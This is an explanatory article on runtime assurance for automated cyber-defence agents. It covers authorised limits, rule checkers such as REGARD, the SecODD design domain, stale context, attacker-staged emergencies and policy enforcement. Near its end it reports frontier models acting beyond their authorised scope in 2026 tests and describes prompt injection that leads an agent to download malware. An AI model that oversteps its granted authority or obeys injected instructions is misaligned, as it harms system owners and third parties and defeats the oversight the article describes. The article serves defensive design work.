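# Runtime assurance for automated cyber defence

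## Automated cyber defence and the purpose of runtime assurance

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect signs of an attack on a computer system and respond to it, often before anyone has looked at them. The response may be small, such as blocking one internet address, or large, such as cutting a server off from the network. Runtime assurance is the set of checks, limits and fallbacks that keep the software's actions within what the system's owners have authorised while it runs. Owners need it because the software acts on working systems, where a wrong action can do as much damage as an attack.

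A defence agent is any program that detects signs of attack and then chooses and carries out a response. Defence agents range from short lists of rules to large language models.

### From alert to action

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from sensor data. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) sorts the sources into five groups: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings, records from inside the operating system, and "high-level inputs" such as the organisation's current goals. These high-level inputs can matter a good deal.

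Suppose a critical application server starts renaming thousands of files. A sensor on the server records each rename, and a detection program compares the records with patterns of known attacks. The program raises an alert because ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key) often renames the files it encrypts. A person or a defence agent then decides what the alert means and how to respond. If they decide to act, the next step is containment, which stops an attack from spreading, in this case by isolating the server from the network. The last step is recovery, when the team removes the malware, restores the files from backup and reconnects the server.

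But administrators also rename files in bulk, for instance during an approved migration to a new storage system. In that case the alert is a false positive, harmless activity that a detector reports as an attack. False positives are common for two reasons. First, most detectors in practice look for signatures, which are fixed marks of known attacks, and Kott and colleagues warn that this method is prone to false positives. Second, harmless events far outnumber those that belong to attacks. Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to real attacks, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones. An analyst can dismiss the false alarms, though this takes some time. An agent that acts on every alert will interrupt about a hundred harmless activities for each attack it stops.

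Analysts usually follow a playbook, a prepared sequence of response steps for one kind of incident. A ransomware playbook might tell them to confirm the alert with a second sensor, isolate the machine, suspend the account that started the process and telephone the owner of the application. The steps come from a fairly standard stock of actions, which runs roughly from mild to disruptive:

1. Collect more data or alert an analyst. Nothing changes on the system.
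2. Block an internet address or domain. Users lose one destination.
3. Stop a process or quarantine a file. One program may fail.
4. Suspend an account. One person loses access, or one automated service on which several other systems depend.
5. Isolate a computer. Everything that it serves goes down with it.
6. Close off a whole section of the network.
7. Delete data or reinstall software. There may be no way back.

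The order is only rough, since the target matters as much as the action. Isolating a receptionist's laptop is a nuisance, but isolating the server that processes payments stops the business. Blocking a single address can also stop the business if the address belongs to its bank.

### Three kinds of defence agent

The simplest defence agent runs a playbook automatically, carrying out the listed steps when a condition holds. Its advantage is that anyone can read the rules and work out in advance what it will do. However, it does nothing about an attack that nobody foresaw. If a server that is being migrated meets the same condition as an infected one, the agent will isolate it too, unless somebody has written an exception.

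A second kind learns its behaviour by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Developers build a simulated network that includes an attacker. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a score, losing points when the attacker takes over a machine or a legitimate service stops. Over many thousands of rounds, training adjusts the agent towards choices that raise its total score. Developers use a simulation because no owner would let an untrained agent practise on live servers, and because, as Kott and colleagues point out, legal or institutional restrictions may keep real operational data out of reach. However, if the simulation never included a file migration, training did not teach the agent that bulk renaming can be harmless, and the agent has no written rules that a reviewer could read to discover the gap.

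Language-model agents are the newest kind, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on agentic AI is mainly about them. Such an agent reads alerts, logs and documents as text and calls other programs to carry out its decisions. It could find the change request that announces the migration, whereas a rule or a policy learned in simulation would do so only if its designers had planned for it. A forged change request could also mislead the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports official warnings that these agents can behave unpredictably and have excessively broad access, and that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

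Real products can mix the three, for example by letting a language model choose which fixed playbook to run.

### From NATO's agents to Cyber Shield

The idea of an agent that fights malware on its own owes much to the NATO research group IST-152, which worked from 2016 to 2020. At its workshop in Prague in October 2017, participants discussed agents that would patrol a friendly network and react far faster than a human could. One of their questions was how to make sure such an agent would not take undesirable destructive actions.

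Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, who co-chaired the workshop, later gave the fullest account of the concept in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023). He describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". Its five functions are sensing the state of its surroundings, planning and selecting actions, negotiating with other agents, executing the plan, and learning from the result. A planner proposes one or more responses, and an action selector compares them with the agent's goals and the system's constraints, removes steps that do not fit, and adds precautionary ones. During execution, the agent monitors the effects and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong.

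Kott acknowledges that the agent could harm the systems it defends. He wants it to anticipate the consequences of its actions and, in exceptional cases, to contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. But most of these safeguards depend on the agent's own judgement. When time is short, Kott allows the agent to replace deliberation with quick condition-action rules, so the careful weighing of side effects is the step it is most likely to skip in an emergency.

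Kott calls autonomy a necessity for cyber defence, reasoning from the case of a vehicle or an industrial robot with malware already on board. There are too few experts to put one in every machine, and the malware may cut or fake the link to a remote defence centre. An attacker who has control of a moving car leaves a second or two to respond, perhaps less. A company server watched by a staffed SOC is in a better position, since the team can normally still reach it, but the shortages of people and time apply there too.

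The British government now plans something similar on a national scale. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, previewed a programme called Cyber Shield in April 2026 and laid out its plans in July. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions the plan needs, including sharing findings between organisations, rapidly blocking malicious domains across the country, and agents that users can trust to make safe changes in real time. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not, and the NCSC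 conceded that some of the functions need significant progress in research.

The July plan came without a timeline. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget then provided about £60 million for a first phase, including a £25 million challenge fund, along with work to scope a regulatory sandbox where companies could try the technology under supervision. By November the NCSC was presenting Cyber Shield as a five-year programme in which it supplies the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* adds that the trade body was still asking how its members could take part. Cyber Shield is therefore a funded plan at an early stage, with questions still to settle, including how far its agents will act without human oversight.

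### The dispute over machine speed

The argument for letting automated defences act without a person is that attackers move too fast for a person to respond. In July the NCSC said that adversaries can already use AI to cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. It also expects "fully autonomous attacks" through every stage of an intrusion before long (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). These are the agency's assessments, not measured times from real intrusions. Attackers also do reconnaissance before they break in, so its speed is a better argument for fast patching than for fast isolation.

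In 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer was measured doubling its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, and it reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. At that rate, a minute's delay allows about seven doublings, or more than hundredfold growth, as long as there are machines left to infect. An analyst cannot read an alert and respond quickly enough to make a difference against a worm this fast.

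The figure comes from *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), which opposes the "machine speed" argument. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, wrote it under the name MalwareTech. He uses Slammer to show that attacks were automated long before generative AI. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins says WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He thinks most criminals have little reason to switch to AI, since they can rent ready-made tools that work better. He concludes that security vendors are selling AI as the answer to an old problem, and that known preventive measures, none of which needs AI, stop even the fastest attacks.

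The NCSC's incident data give him some support. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) summarises the agency's review of 337 incidents, which found that most of the successful attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. Where attackers used AI, the agency saw no new kind of attack result. Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly about Cyber Shield made much the same complaint, saying that attackers usually get in through weak passwords and poor configuration.

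Hutchins is probably right that most organisations should spend any extra money on prevention. But if anything, his history shows that people cannot respond in time, since the worms he describes spread faster than people could respond, even without AI. Prevention makes it rarer for a server to start encrypting its own files, but once one has started, a person or an automated system still has to decide whether to take it offline.

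In September 2026 the NCSC itself published a more awkward objection, *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out the post's reasoning. An attacker's problems are largely technical and have a clear measure of success, which is whether the exploit works or the malware reports back to its owner. Automated tools do well with a signal like that. Defence often has no such signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Mistakes in defence also do more harm, since a failed attack may simply achieve nothing, while a bad firewall rule or patch breaks a live business. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that defenders therefore cannot use AI in the way attackers can.

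One reply is that attackers are less free than this suggests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, points out that an attacker's agent can expose its operator, who may then go to prison. That is a fair correction, but it does not help the defender much. Krell also suggests that organisations approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance and keep human approval for the rest, which helps more.

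Chismon's argument that a human must weigh each action because mistakes are damaging holds only if nothing else can limit the damage. He leaves room for other ways to limit it. He advises organisations to start by automating the lowest-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes his call for research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He also accepts that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

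### What runtime assurance is

Runtime assurance is meant to solve part of that problem. The term comes from flight control and refers to checks and fallbacks that keep a system within stated limits while it operates, even when its main decision-maker errs. In a defence agent, the main decision-maker is whatever picks the action, whether a rule, a learned policy or a language model. The limits are the actions, targets, times and conditions that the owner has authorised.

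Runtime assurance differs from testing before deployment, in which a team might run the agent through 500 staged incidents and count the wrong isolations. Kott and colleagues hoped that better test facilities would one day give "informal guarantees" of an agent's behaviour with acceptable confidence. But a test only samples the situations that somebody thought to stage. Runtime assurance has to deal with the commands the agent issues in operation, including in situations that no test included, such as a particular migration.

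Runtime assurance is also easy to confuse with intrusion detection, since both monitor a running system and flag problems. Intrusion detection looks for attackers and would flag the renaming of files, whereas runtime assurance checks the defending agent's response, such as an order to isolate the server. An audit examines the same order afterwards and can establish who gave the agent its authority and whether it overstepped, but by then the server has been offline for hours.

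The phrase "even when its main decision-maker errs" is the most important part, because a check that relies on the agent's own judgement of its action will fail whenever that judgement is wrong, which is when the owner needs the check. The NATO workshop considered a crude physical remedy for weapon systems, which was to put the lethal equipment on a separate tier that the learning software cannot reach, even if the agent goes rogue. Checks on a defence agent have to be subtler, because the agent needs access to the servers it defends.

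An agent can respect every limit and still make a bad decision, such as isolating the wrong machine or doing nothing throughout an attack. Runtime assurance restricts what a bad decision can do, but it does not ensure that the agent makes good ones.

The application server is still renaming files. No analyst has opened the alert, but the agent can isolate the server at once. The rename records alone are not enough to tell whether this is ransomware or the approved migration. If it is ransomware, every minute of waiting means more lost files and gives the malware a chance to reach other machines. If it is the migration, isolating the server will take down a critical application with its files half moved.

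## Authorised limits: which actions the system may take by itself

Authorised limits are the stated set of actions, targets, times and conditions within which a defence agent may act without asking. The owner has to write these limits down rather than simply trust the agent to, for example, leave the payment server alone. They must be precise enough that someone who knows the facts can tell whether a proposed action, such as isolating the application server at 14:05 on Tuesday, falls within them.

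*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent loses its advantage in speed if it waits for human approval at every step. Owners can instead approve a rule once, as a bank does when it lets a clerk grant loans up to a fixed sum. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the result a delegation envelope. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing outside it.

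### Permission, authority and judgement

Authorised limits are different from technical permissions, which are whatever the agent's credentials (its accounts, passwords and keys) let it do. For example, an agent that isolates infected computers might log in to a management tool with an account that can isolate any computer in the company at any hour. The owner may want the agent to isolate laptops freely, get approval for servers, and isolate nothing during a migration. The credentials do not contain these rules, so some other component has to enforce them. If the limits allow an action that the credentials do not, the agent will attempt it in the middle of an attack and fail.

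Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, explains why this gap matters more for software than for staff. Employees often have access they are not supposed to use freely, but supervision, professional norms and fear of dismissal restrain them. An administrator who could isolate the application server with one click would probably phone the application's owner first. An agent has no job to lose, and nobody can assume it will recognise an exceptional case and hold back. The owner therefore has to spell out limits that the organisation used to leave to people.

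An action can be authorised and still be a mistake. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems, and which achieves it by turning all the systems off. Limits can rule that out. But suppose they let the agent isolate any laptop at any time, and a false positive leads it to isolate the finance director's laptop an hour before the annual results are due. That is a mistake, even though the agent's credentials and limits both allow it. An agent can also be right that a server is infected but have no authority to isolate it. An owner who sets limits accepts that the limits will sometimes block the correct response.

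*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding which actions an owner should hand over to the system: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse the action, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify that it was right, and how exposed the decision is to an adversary. For isolating the application server, the criteria conflict. Isolation is urgent if the cause is ransomware, and a technician can reverse it in minutes by reconnecting the cable or restoring the network rule. But the consequences are serious, the rename records alone are not enough to verify that it is right, and anyone who can write to the server can produce those records.

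*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) sets limits for agents that manage cloud software according to the environment in which they act. An agent may change a development system by itself, may change a staging system if it notifies someone, and needs approval to change a production system (one that serves real users). Deletion needs approval in development and staging, and the agent may not delete anything in production. The paper also ties each approval to one exact command and gives it an expiry time, so that an agent cannot reuse it for something else.

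Lohn and colleagues report that companies set the level of autonomy themselves, and that outsiders often cannot see the reasoning because vendors treat it as intellectual property.

### REGARD's rules of engagement

Armies give their troops rules of engagement, which state when they may use force. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the kind of autonomous agent that Kott and the NATO group described. REGARD is a rule checker that sits between the part of the agent that plans a response and the part that carries it out. It divides actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need an operator's confirmation and those the agent must never take.

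A domain expert, meaning someone who understands the business and its security needs, writes the rules. Each rule has an identifier and describes the actions to which it applies by three features:

- the source, such as a username or an internet address
- the type of action, for example create, read, update or delete
- the scope, meaning the target, such as a directory or a server

The rest of the rule determines the outcome. A constraint allows the action, denies it, or allows it and logs it for an administrator. Where necessary, a final action, such as an error message, replaces the planned one. An optional "handler" is extra code for conditions too complicated for simple matching.

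Suppose the agent wants to delete a file. REGARD handles the proposal in four steps:

1. The planner sends REGARD the action, its source and its target.
2. REGARD compares these with its rules, using text patterns so that one rule can cover many targets.
3. It produces a final action, which may be the original one, a modified one or a refusal.
4. It passes the result to the component that executes actions.

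If no rule matches an action, REGARD blocks it. This is safer than allowing everything that nobody thought to forbid, but Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that the expert must write and maintain rules for every action the agent might need. The planner and the executor cannot access the rule-editing interface, so the agent cannot use that interface to loosen its own limits.

When two rules match the same action and disagree, REGARD applies the more restrictive one. In the paper's example, one rule forbids deleting anything under the directory "/users" and another allows deleting "/users/admin", so REGARD refuses to delete "/users/admin". This is cautious, but it means that a narrow permission can never make an exception to a broad prohibition. If an owner forbids isolating production servers, adding a rule that allows it when two sensors confirm ransomware would have no effect.

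The same principle works well for the migration, however. The owner can allow isolation of the application server in general and add a narrow rule that forbids it while files are moving, and that rule will take precedence. But a REGARD rule has no field for time, so the expert would have to put the migration window into a handler, which means writing code.

Panigrahi and colleagues present two case studies. The first is a website whose rules forbid deleting any page or reading anything in the administrators' directory. REGARD answers each forbidden request with a 404 error. The second is a network whose rules forbid opening connections to a particular server or changing the firewall by adding rules. They ran part of the second case as a short program, which correctly returned "CLOSED" when it received a request to connect to the server.

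These demonstrations are weak evidence, even for a prototype, because all four rules are denials and REGARD denies by default. It would have refused the same requests with no rules loaded. The published code handles a matching denial and a missing rule but contains no branch that lets an allowed action through. None of the listed constraints is for asking a person, although asking is one of REGARD's three classes and the paper mentions that its web interface could seek an administrator's input. None of the rules concerns isolating a computer or suspending an account, and the paper measures neither speed nor errors. REGARD is useful mainly as a clear design for writing limits down, and the demonstrations don't show how it would perform in a working SOC.

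### A design domain for cyber defence

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, which might include a dry motorway but not a snowy farm track. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the concept to defence agents and includes a time field, which REGARD's rules lack.

They describe every possible action by four dimensions. *A* is the class of asset, such as a laptop, an account or a section of the network. *T* is the period in which the action takes place, such as normal operation or a maintenance window. *D* is the sensitivity of the data involved, and *P* is the defensive response, from observing to changing policy. The authorised limits, which they call the Security ODD, are a subset of all the combinations:

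ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Five asset classes, four periods, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses give 420 combinations, and the owner selects those that the agent may carry out. Selecting combinations allows distinctions that are impossible with four separate lists of approved values. If "server", "migration window" and "isolate" each appeared on a list, the agent would be allowed to isolate a server during a migration. By selecting combinations, the owner can rule that out and still allow the agent to isolate a laptop during a migration or a server on an ordinary day.

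Kang and colleagues add a predicate (a yes-or-no test), written Φ, that can temporarily widen the domain under stated conditions. Φ uses observable facts, such as the severity of the incident, to determine whether an action that the ordinary limits exclude is allowed.

Their worked example is a set of limits that a company's SOC might declare:

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden | What follows |
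|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production; accounts confined to a test environment | Production access roles; customer-facing services | The agent may isolate or revoke the first group; the second needs two approvals |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze periods | If information about planned changes is missing or stale, the agent may only advise |
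| Data | Public, internal, or rated low under the Korean ISMS-P scheme | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit authorisation in advance |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow down traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation; change policy across several organisations | A forbidden action costs the owner its evidence of due care |

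Suppose the agent proposes to isolate an infected test machine that holds only internal data, on a normal working day. Every value is in the authorised column, so the agent can go ahead. If the same machine holds trade secrets, the third row requires prior authorisation from a person. If a planned deployment is under way, the second row rules out isolation, whatever data the machine holds.

In the table, "forbidden" means that two people must approve in the first row but comes close to "never" in the last. An agent needs to know which meaning applies so that it can tell whether to request approval or refuse. The columns also don't cover every system. An internal payroll server in live use, for example, is neither a computer outside production nor a customer-facing service. The formal definition covers only what the owner has authorised, so the payroll server falls outside the limits, but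 an engineer who read only the "forbidden" column might conclude that the agent may act on it.

### The migration that the limits left out

In Kang and colleagues' Scenario A, an approved migration renames the files. The agent isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account the application uses to reach other systems. This disrupts a service that customers use.

Reviewers then check whether the action was within the declared limits, whether there is enough evidence to reconstruct it, whether a qualified person could have overridden it in time, and whether the team had rehearsed the rollback (the steps for undoing it). The action passes the last three checks but fails the first, because the limits did not encode the migration window. The logs and rollback could not make up for this, since customers had already lost their service.

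Kang and colleagues state that this is an analysis of a scenario, not a measurement from a working SOC. The three passes are assumptions in that scenario, so they illustrate how an auditor could separate the questions but provide no evidence of how often real agents would pass or fail.

The reviewers could judge the action non-conforming because they knew about the migration, but the agent did not. Any check that ran at the time would have classified the moment as normal operation and might well have let the agent isolate the server. If a limit depends on a fact the system lacks, reviewers can use the limit to assign responsibility afterwards, but it cannot keep the server online. Kang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure partly to the company that deployed the agent, which had not connected it to the record of planned changes.

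Scenario A may also classify its response too leniently. It treats the whole response as reversible containment, but elsewhere the paper gives freezing an application's account on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action, which belongs in a stricter category. An owner can avoid this by classifying each step of a playbook separately, so that a drastic later step is not given the same category as a mild first one.

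The three proposed remedies are that the agent should only give advice when information about planned changes is missing, that it should need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and that it should lose its authority over a class of critical assets after repeated false positives there. The first remedy would have kept the server online. The second depends on whether the two signs can share an innocent cause. A migration renames many files and also causes a burst of disk reads and writes, so sensors measuring those two things would both raise a false alarm. A better second sign would be one that a migration does not produce, such as a ransom note.

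### When the context is out of date

The rule about stale information requires somebody to define "stale". Suppose the agent copies the calendar of planned changes once an hour, and the owner treats a copy as stale after 60 minutes. The agent makes a copy at 13:30, when the migration is scheduled for 18:00. At 13:50 the application team brings the migration forward to 14:00. At 14:05 the agent detects the renaming and checks its copy, which still shows the 18:00 start but counts as fresh because it is only 35 minutes old.

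Copying the calendar every minute would nearly close this gap. However, a stricter definition of "stale" also makes the agent fall back to advice whenever the calendar goes down for a few minutes, and an attacker who could block the calendar could switch off automatic containment before starting the ransomware. The owner has to decide which failure would be worse on each machine. Isolating a laptop based on old information is probably better than waiting, but for the application server it may be better to wait for a person.

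Approvals can also become outdated before an action takes effect. Shajari proposes giving the agent's current authority a version number, which he calls an epoch. In his example, a trading agent receives authorisation for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before it goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch advances to 42. The enforcement point, the component that checks each action before it takes effect, compares the numbers and rejects the order. The agent must then obtain a new authorisation under epoch 42 before it can trade.

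The same method would help a defence agent whose isolation order had been waiting in a queue when the migration window opened. But the epoch advances only when the system registers a change that affects the agent's authority. No such change reached the system in the calendar example, so the epoch would have stayed the same and the order would have passed. Shajari tested his scheme only in simulated trading, and he notes that the strength of the protection depends on how the final step takes effect.

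He also distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the present situation, two questions that people tend to confuse. If a genuine test report on the ransomware detector is only a month old, but the testers ran it on ordinary office days, the report is still valid on the day of the migration but does not apply to it.

### Emergencies that an attacker can stage

In Kang and colleagues' example of their widening predicate, a high-severity ransomware indicator combined with a fresh attestation may temporarily allow the agent to isolate production assets that the ordinary limits protect. An attestation is usually a signed statement that a machine or program is in a known, unaltered state.

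Widening the agent's authority during an alarm is reasonable, because the agent can then respond to ransomware spreading through the production network at night without waiting for two signatures. But an attacker can set off an alarm to exploit that authority. Someone who wants the application server offline could rename a few thousand files on it to make the agent take it offline. Attesting that the agent's software is genuine would not prevent this, because genuine software would be responding to a staged event. Panigrahi and colleagues briefly mention this danger, noting that attackers may want a defender to take a particular action.

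An attacker who can rename files on a server can probably encrypt them too, so faking an emergency often gains the attacker nothing. It helps when a small foothold triggers a large response. For example, an intruder who can write to one shared folder might cause the agent to isolate the whole server, or an alarm on one machine might widen the agent's authority over fifty others. At a minimum, the wider authority should therefore extend little beyond the machine that raised the alarm.

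*AIRGuard* (2026) offers a stricter principle for agents that use software tools. An agent may reason from anything it reads or observes, but only the user's task, trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with side effects. This works well against a forged email that tells the agent to isolate the server, because an email has no authority. It does not solve the problem of the staged alarm, where the attacker meets the condition of a widening rule that the owner wrote in advance and that therefore counts as trusted policy.

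Suppose that waiting for an analyst costs £200,000 if a server has ransomware and nothing if it does not, while isolating the server wrongly costs £50,000. Isolating at once is then cheaper on average when the chance of ransomware is above 20 per cent. A severe alarm might normally exceed that threshold. Once attackers learn that the alarm automatically takes the server down, however, they have a reason to fake it, and a smaller share of alarms will come from real ransomware. Automatic isolation then saves less on average, and if the share falls below 20 per cent, it costs more than waiting.

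*Toward a Science of Intent* requires an agent to have more confidence before it takes a more severe action. This works against the widening predicate, but the two are compatible as long as the owner distinguishes the severity of the attack from the severity of the response. A severe attack is a reason to act fast, but a drastic response still requires better evidence. An emergency rule based only on the attack's severity will approve drastic actions based on whatever evidence the attacker chooses to show.

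The safest fix is to add a condition that the attacker cannot easily produce. A shift leader could declare the emergency, or a sensor on a separate machine could confirm that files have become unreadable. Lohn and colleagues suggest that thresholds for autonomy might vary with the threat, as the American DEFCON levels of military readiness do. Because people set those levels, an attacker would find it harder to stage an emergency, but someone would have to be available to set them. Lohn and colleagues leave open whether exceptional circumstances justify more autonomy at all, and whether some actions should always require a person.

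### Effects on other people's systems

Suppose the application server also sends stock data to a supplier in another country. Isolating the server is an action on the owner's own machine, but it also stops the supplier's ordering system. Suppose instead that the agent traces the malware to a rented server abroad, logs in and deletes the attacker's files. An owner can delegate only the authority it has, and it has none over the rented server, so it cannot authorise the agent to log in. Permission would have to come from whoever controls that server, or from the law. Panigrahi and colleagues hold that an owner must explicitly define any rule for acting on a foreign network and examine it closely before deployment. They also hold that administrators must make clear what is off limits so that the agent does not provoke anyone or violate international law.

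The legal position on side effects such as the supplier's outage is less clear. Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts, including some from the international legal community, and found that when an agent fails, it could be unclear who is at fault and how to assess the damages. They saw no need for immediate regulation, since existing security products and contractors raise similar questions. But they considered defensive agents that operate beyond their own network an additional legal problem that would need further guidance.

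International rules do not set these limits, according to *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper by Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani that the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada published in July 2026. United Nations norms for cyberspace cover the conduct of states, but private companies will operate most defence agents. If an electricity company's agent blocks traffic and disturbs a neighbouring country's grid, that country may take it for a hostile act even though no government decided to do it. Yazdinejad and colleagues place such cases in a grey zone between state responsibility and operator liability. They find general principles in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's recommendation on AI, but no enforceable limits on defences that act in milliseconds.

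They propose four principles of their own:

1. **Policy rules bound what the agent may do.** The operator declares an "autonomy envelope" that lists the automatic actions it permits and the assets the agent must not touch. The envelope also sets how long an automatic measure may last before a person renews it, and what the agent does if its sensors fail.
2. **The agent turns to a person when an action crosses a threshold.** Triggers include effects on another organisation's systems, the use of deception and any widening of a block.
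3. **Third parties can audit the decisions.** The operator keeps protected logs that connect each event to the agent's assessment and action, and records which version of the model and policy was in force.
4. **Operators coordinate across borders.** They notify neighbours of likely effects, agree on channels in advance and share standards for envelopes and audits.

The second principle comes with a formula. The agent must escalate and restrict its actions if

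*t* > *T* or confidence < *τ*<sub>C</sub> or risk > *τ*<sub>R</sub> or externality > *τ*<sub>X</sub>

Here *t* is presumably how long the agent has been acting alone, *T* is the maximum, and each *τ* is a threshold that operators and regulators set. Externality means the effect on others. The conditions are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough to require escalation. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of an attack must still escalate if isolating the server would cut off the supplier.

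These proposals are not yet binding, and they contain a tension that the paper does not fully resolve. In its main example, an agent may have to isolate a compromised power grid substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures. This can easily affect a neighbouring grid, so the second principle requires a person to decide, but a person cannot respond in milliseconds. Yazdinejad and colleagues allow the agent to enter a mode with reduced authority instead of waiting. The owner must then decide what that mode permits. Failures may still spread to the neighbour if the agent cannot isolate the substation, but if it can, the threshold has not protected the neighbour from the agent's action.

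Neighbouring organisations can settle some of this beforehand. For example, two grid operators could agree that either may isolate a shared connection for up to five minutes without asking, provided it immediately sends an automatic notice. The fourth principle provides for such agreements, which secure the other party's consent in a way that a company's own limits cannot. The paper's emergency exception needs more care. It lets an agent alter protected safety equipment under "emergency authority", so an attacker who can stage an emergency could reach equipment that the operator had tried to protect.

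## Policy-aware autonomy: reading a policy and being held to it

Authorised limits have no effect until someone connects them to what the agent does. An owner can put the policy, the written rules for the agent, in the agent's instructions, in its training, or in a separate program that judges each action before it takes effect. Instructions and training both aim at policy-aware autonomy, which means that the agent itself takes the policy into account when it chooses an action. A separate program, such as REGARD, holds the agent to the policy whether or not the agent knows that the policy exists.

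### Instructions, training and a separate judge

A language-model agent works from a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. An owner can add "do not isolate the payment server without asking" to the prompt in a minute. The agent may then apply this instruction sensibly to a case nobody listed, such as a backup server that has temporarily taken over payments. But the instruction only makes compliance more likely, because nothing in the model checks its output against the prompt and blocks output that conflicts with it.

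Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's warning that an AI agent lacks common sense and may interpret its instructions literally or in unexpected ways. Instructions can also be lost during a long task, when the software around the model compresses earlier text to make room. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions.

Developers who use reinforcement learning can put the policy into the agent's training instead. The simplest way is a penalty. Training then looks for the behaviour that achieves

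maximum E[ Σ (*r<sub>t</sub>* − *λc<sub>t</sub>*) ]

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the score at step *t*, *c<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the action at that step breaks the policy and 0 if it does not, *λ* is the size of the penalty, and E is the average over many simulated incidents. A penalty is a price. If breaking the rule costs 50 points and isolating a protected server saves 80, training will favour breaking the rule.

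The alternative is a constraint, which limits violations directly:

maximum E[ Σ *r<sub>t</sub>* ] subject to E[ Σ *c<sub>t</sub>* ] ≤ *d*

Here a higher score cannot make up for violations beyond the limit *d*. But the limit applies to the average, so if *d* is 0.01 violations per incident, an agent that breaks the rule ten times in 1,000 incidents still meets it. Setting *d* to zero does not guarantee that the agent will never break the rule, because training can only estimate the average from the incidents in the simulation. At best, training can ensure a low rate of violations in situations like the ones it included.

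A separate program can guarantee that no action that breaks the written rules takes effect, whatever led the agent to propose it. The guarantee holds if all actions must pass through an enforcement point and the facts it receives are correct.

This holds only if the program applies fixed rules, so that the same facts always produce the same answer. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) instead used a second language model as the judge. It reads the policy as a prompt and classifies the agent's inputs and outputs. In a test on a real SOC application, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the best judge, GPT-4o, classified 70 per cent of the inputs and 68 per cent of the outputs correctly. Newer models would surely do better, and Kholkar and Ahuja present the judge only as a first line of defence. Still, a judge of this kind has the same weakness as any policy in a prompt, because the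 owner has only moved the policy to another model's prompt.

### Why awareness is not enough

The argument for a separate program has four premises.

1. **An agent that has the policy in its prompt or training will sometimes propose an action that breaks it.** Frontier models repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope in tests during 2026, and CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports 19 autonomous actions involving real people or organisations across ten runs of one government-backed assessment.
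2. **Attackers can make such proposals more likely.** The usual method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A defence agent can hardly avoid such material, because its job is to read emails, file names and logs that attackers have written.
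3. **One forbidden action can do serious harm before anyone corrects it.** Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after the 2026 incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.
4. **If the agent's own reading of the policy is the only barrier, whatever corrupts that reading also removes the barrier.**

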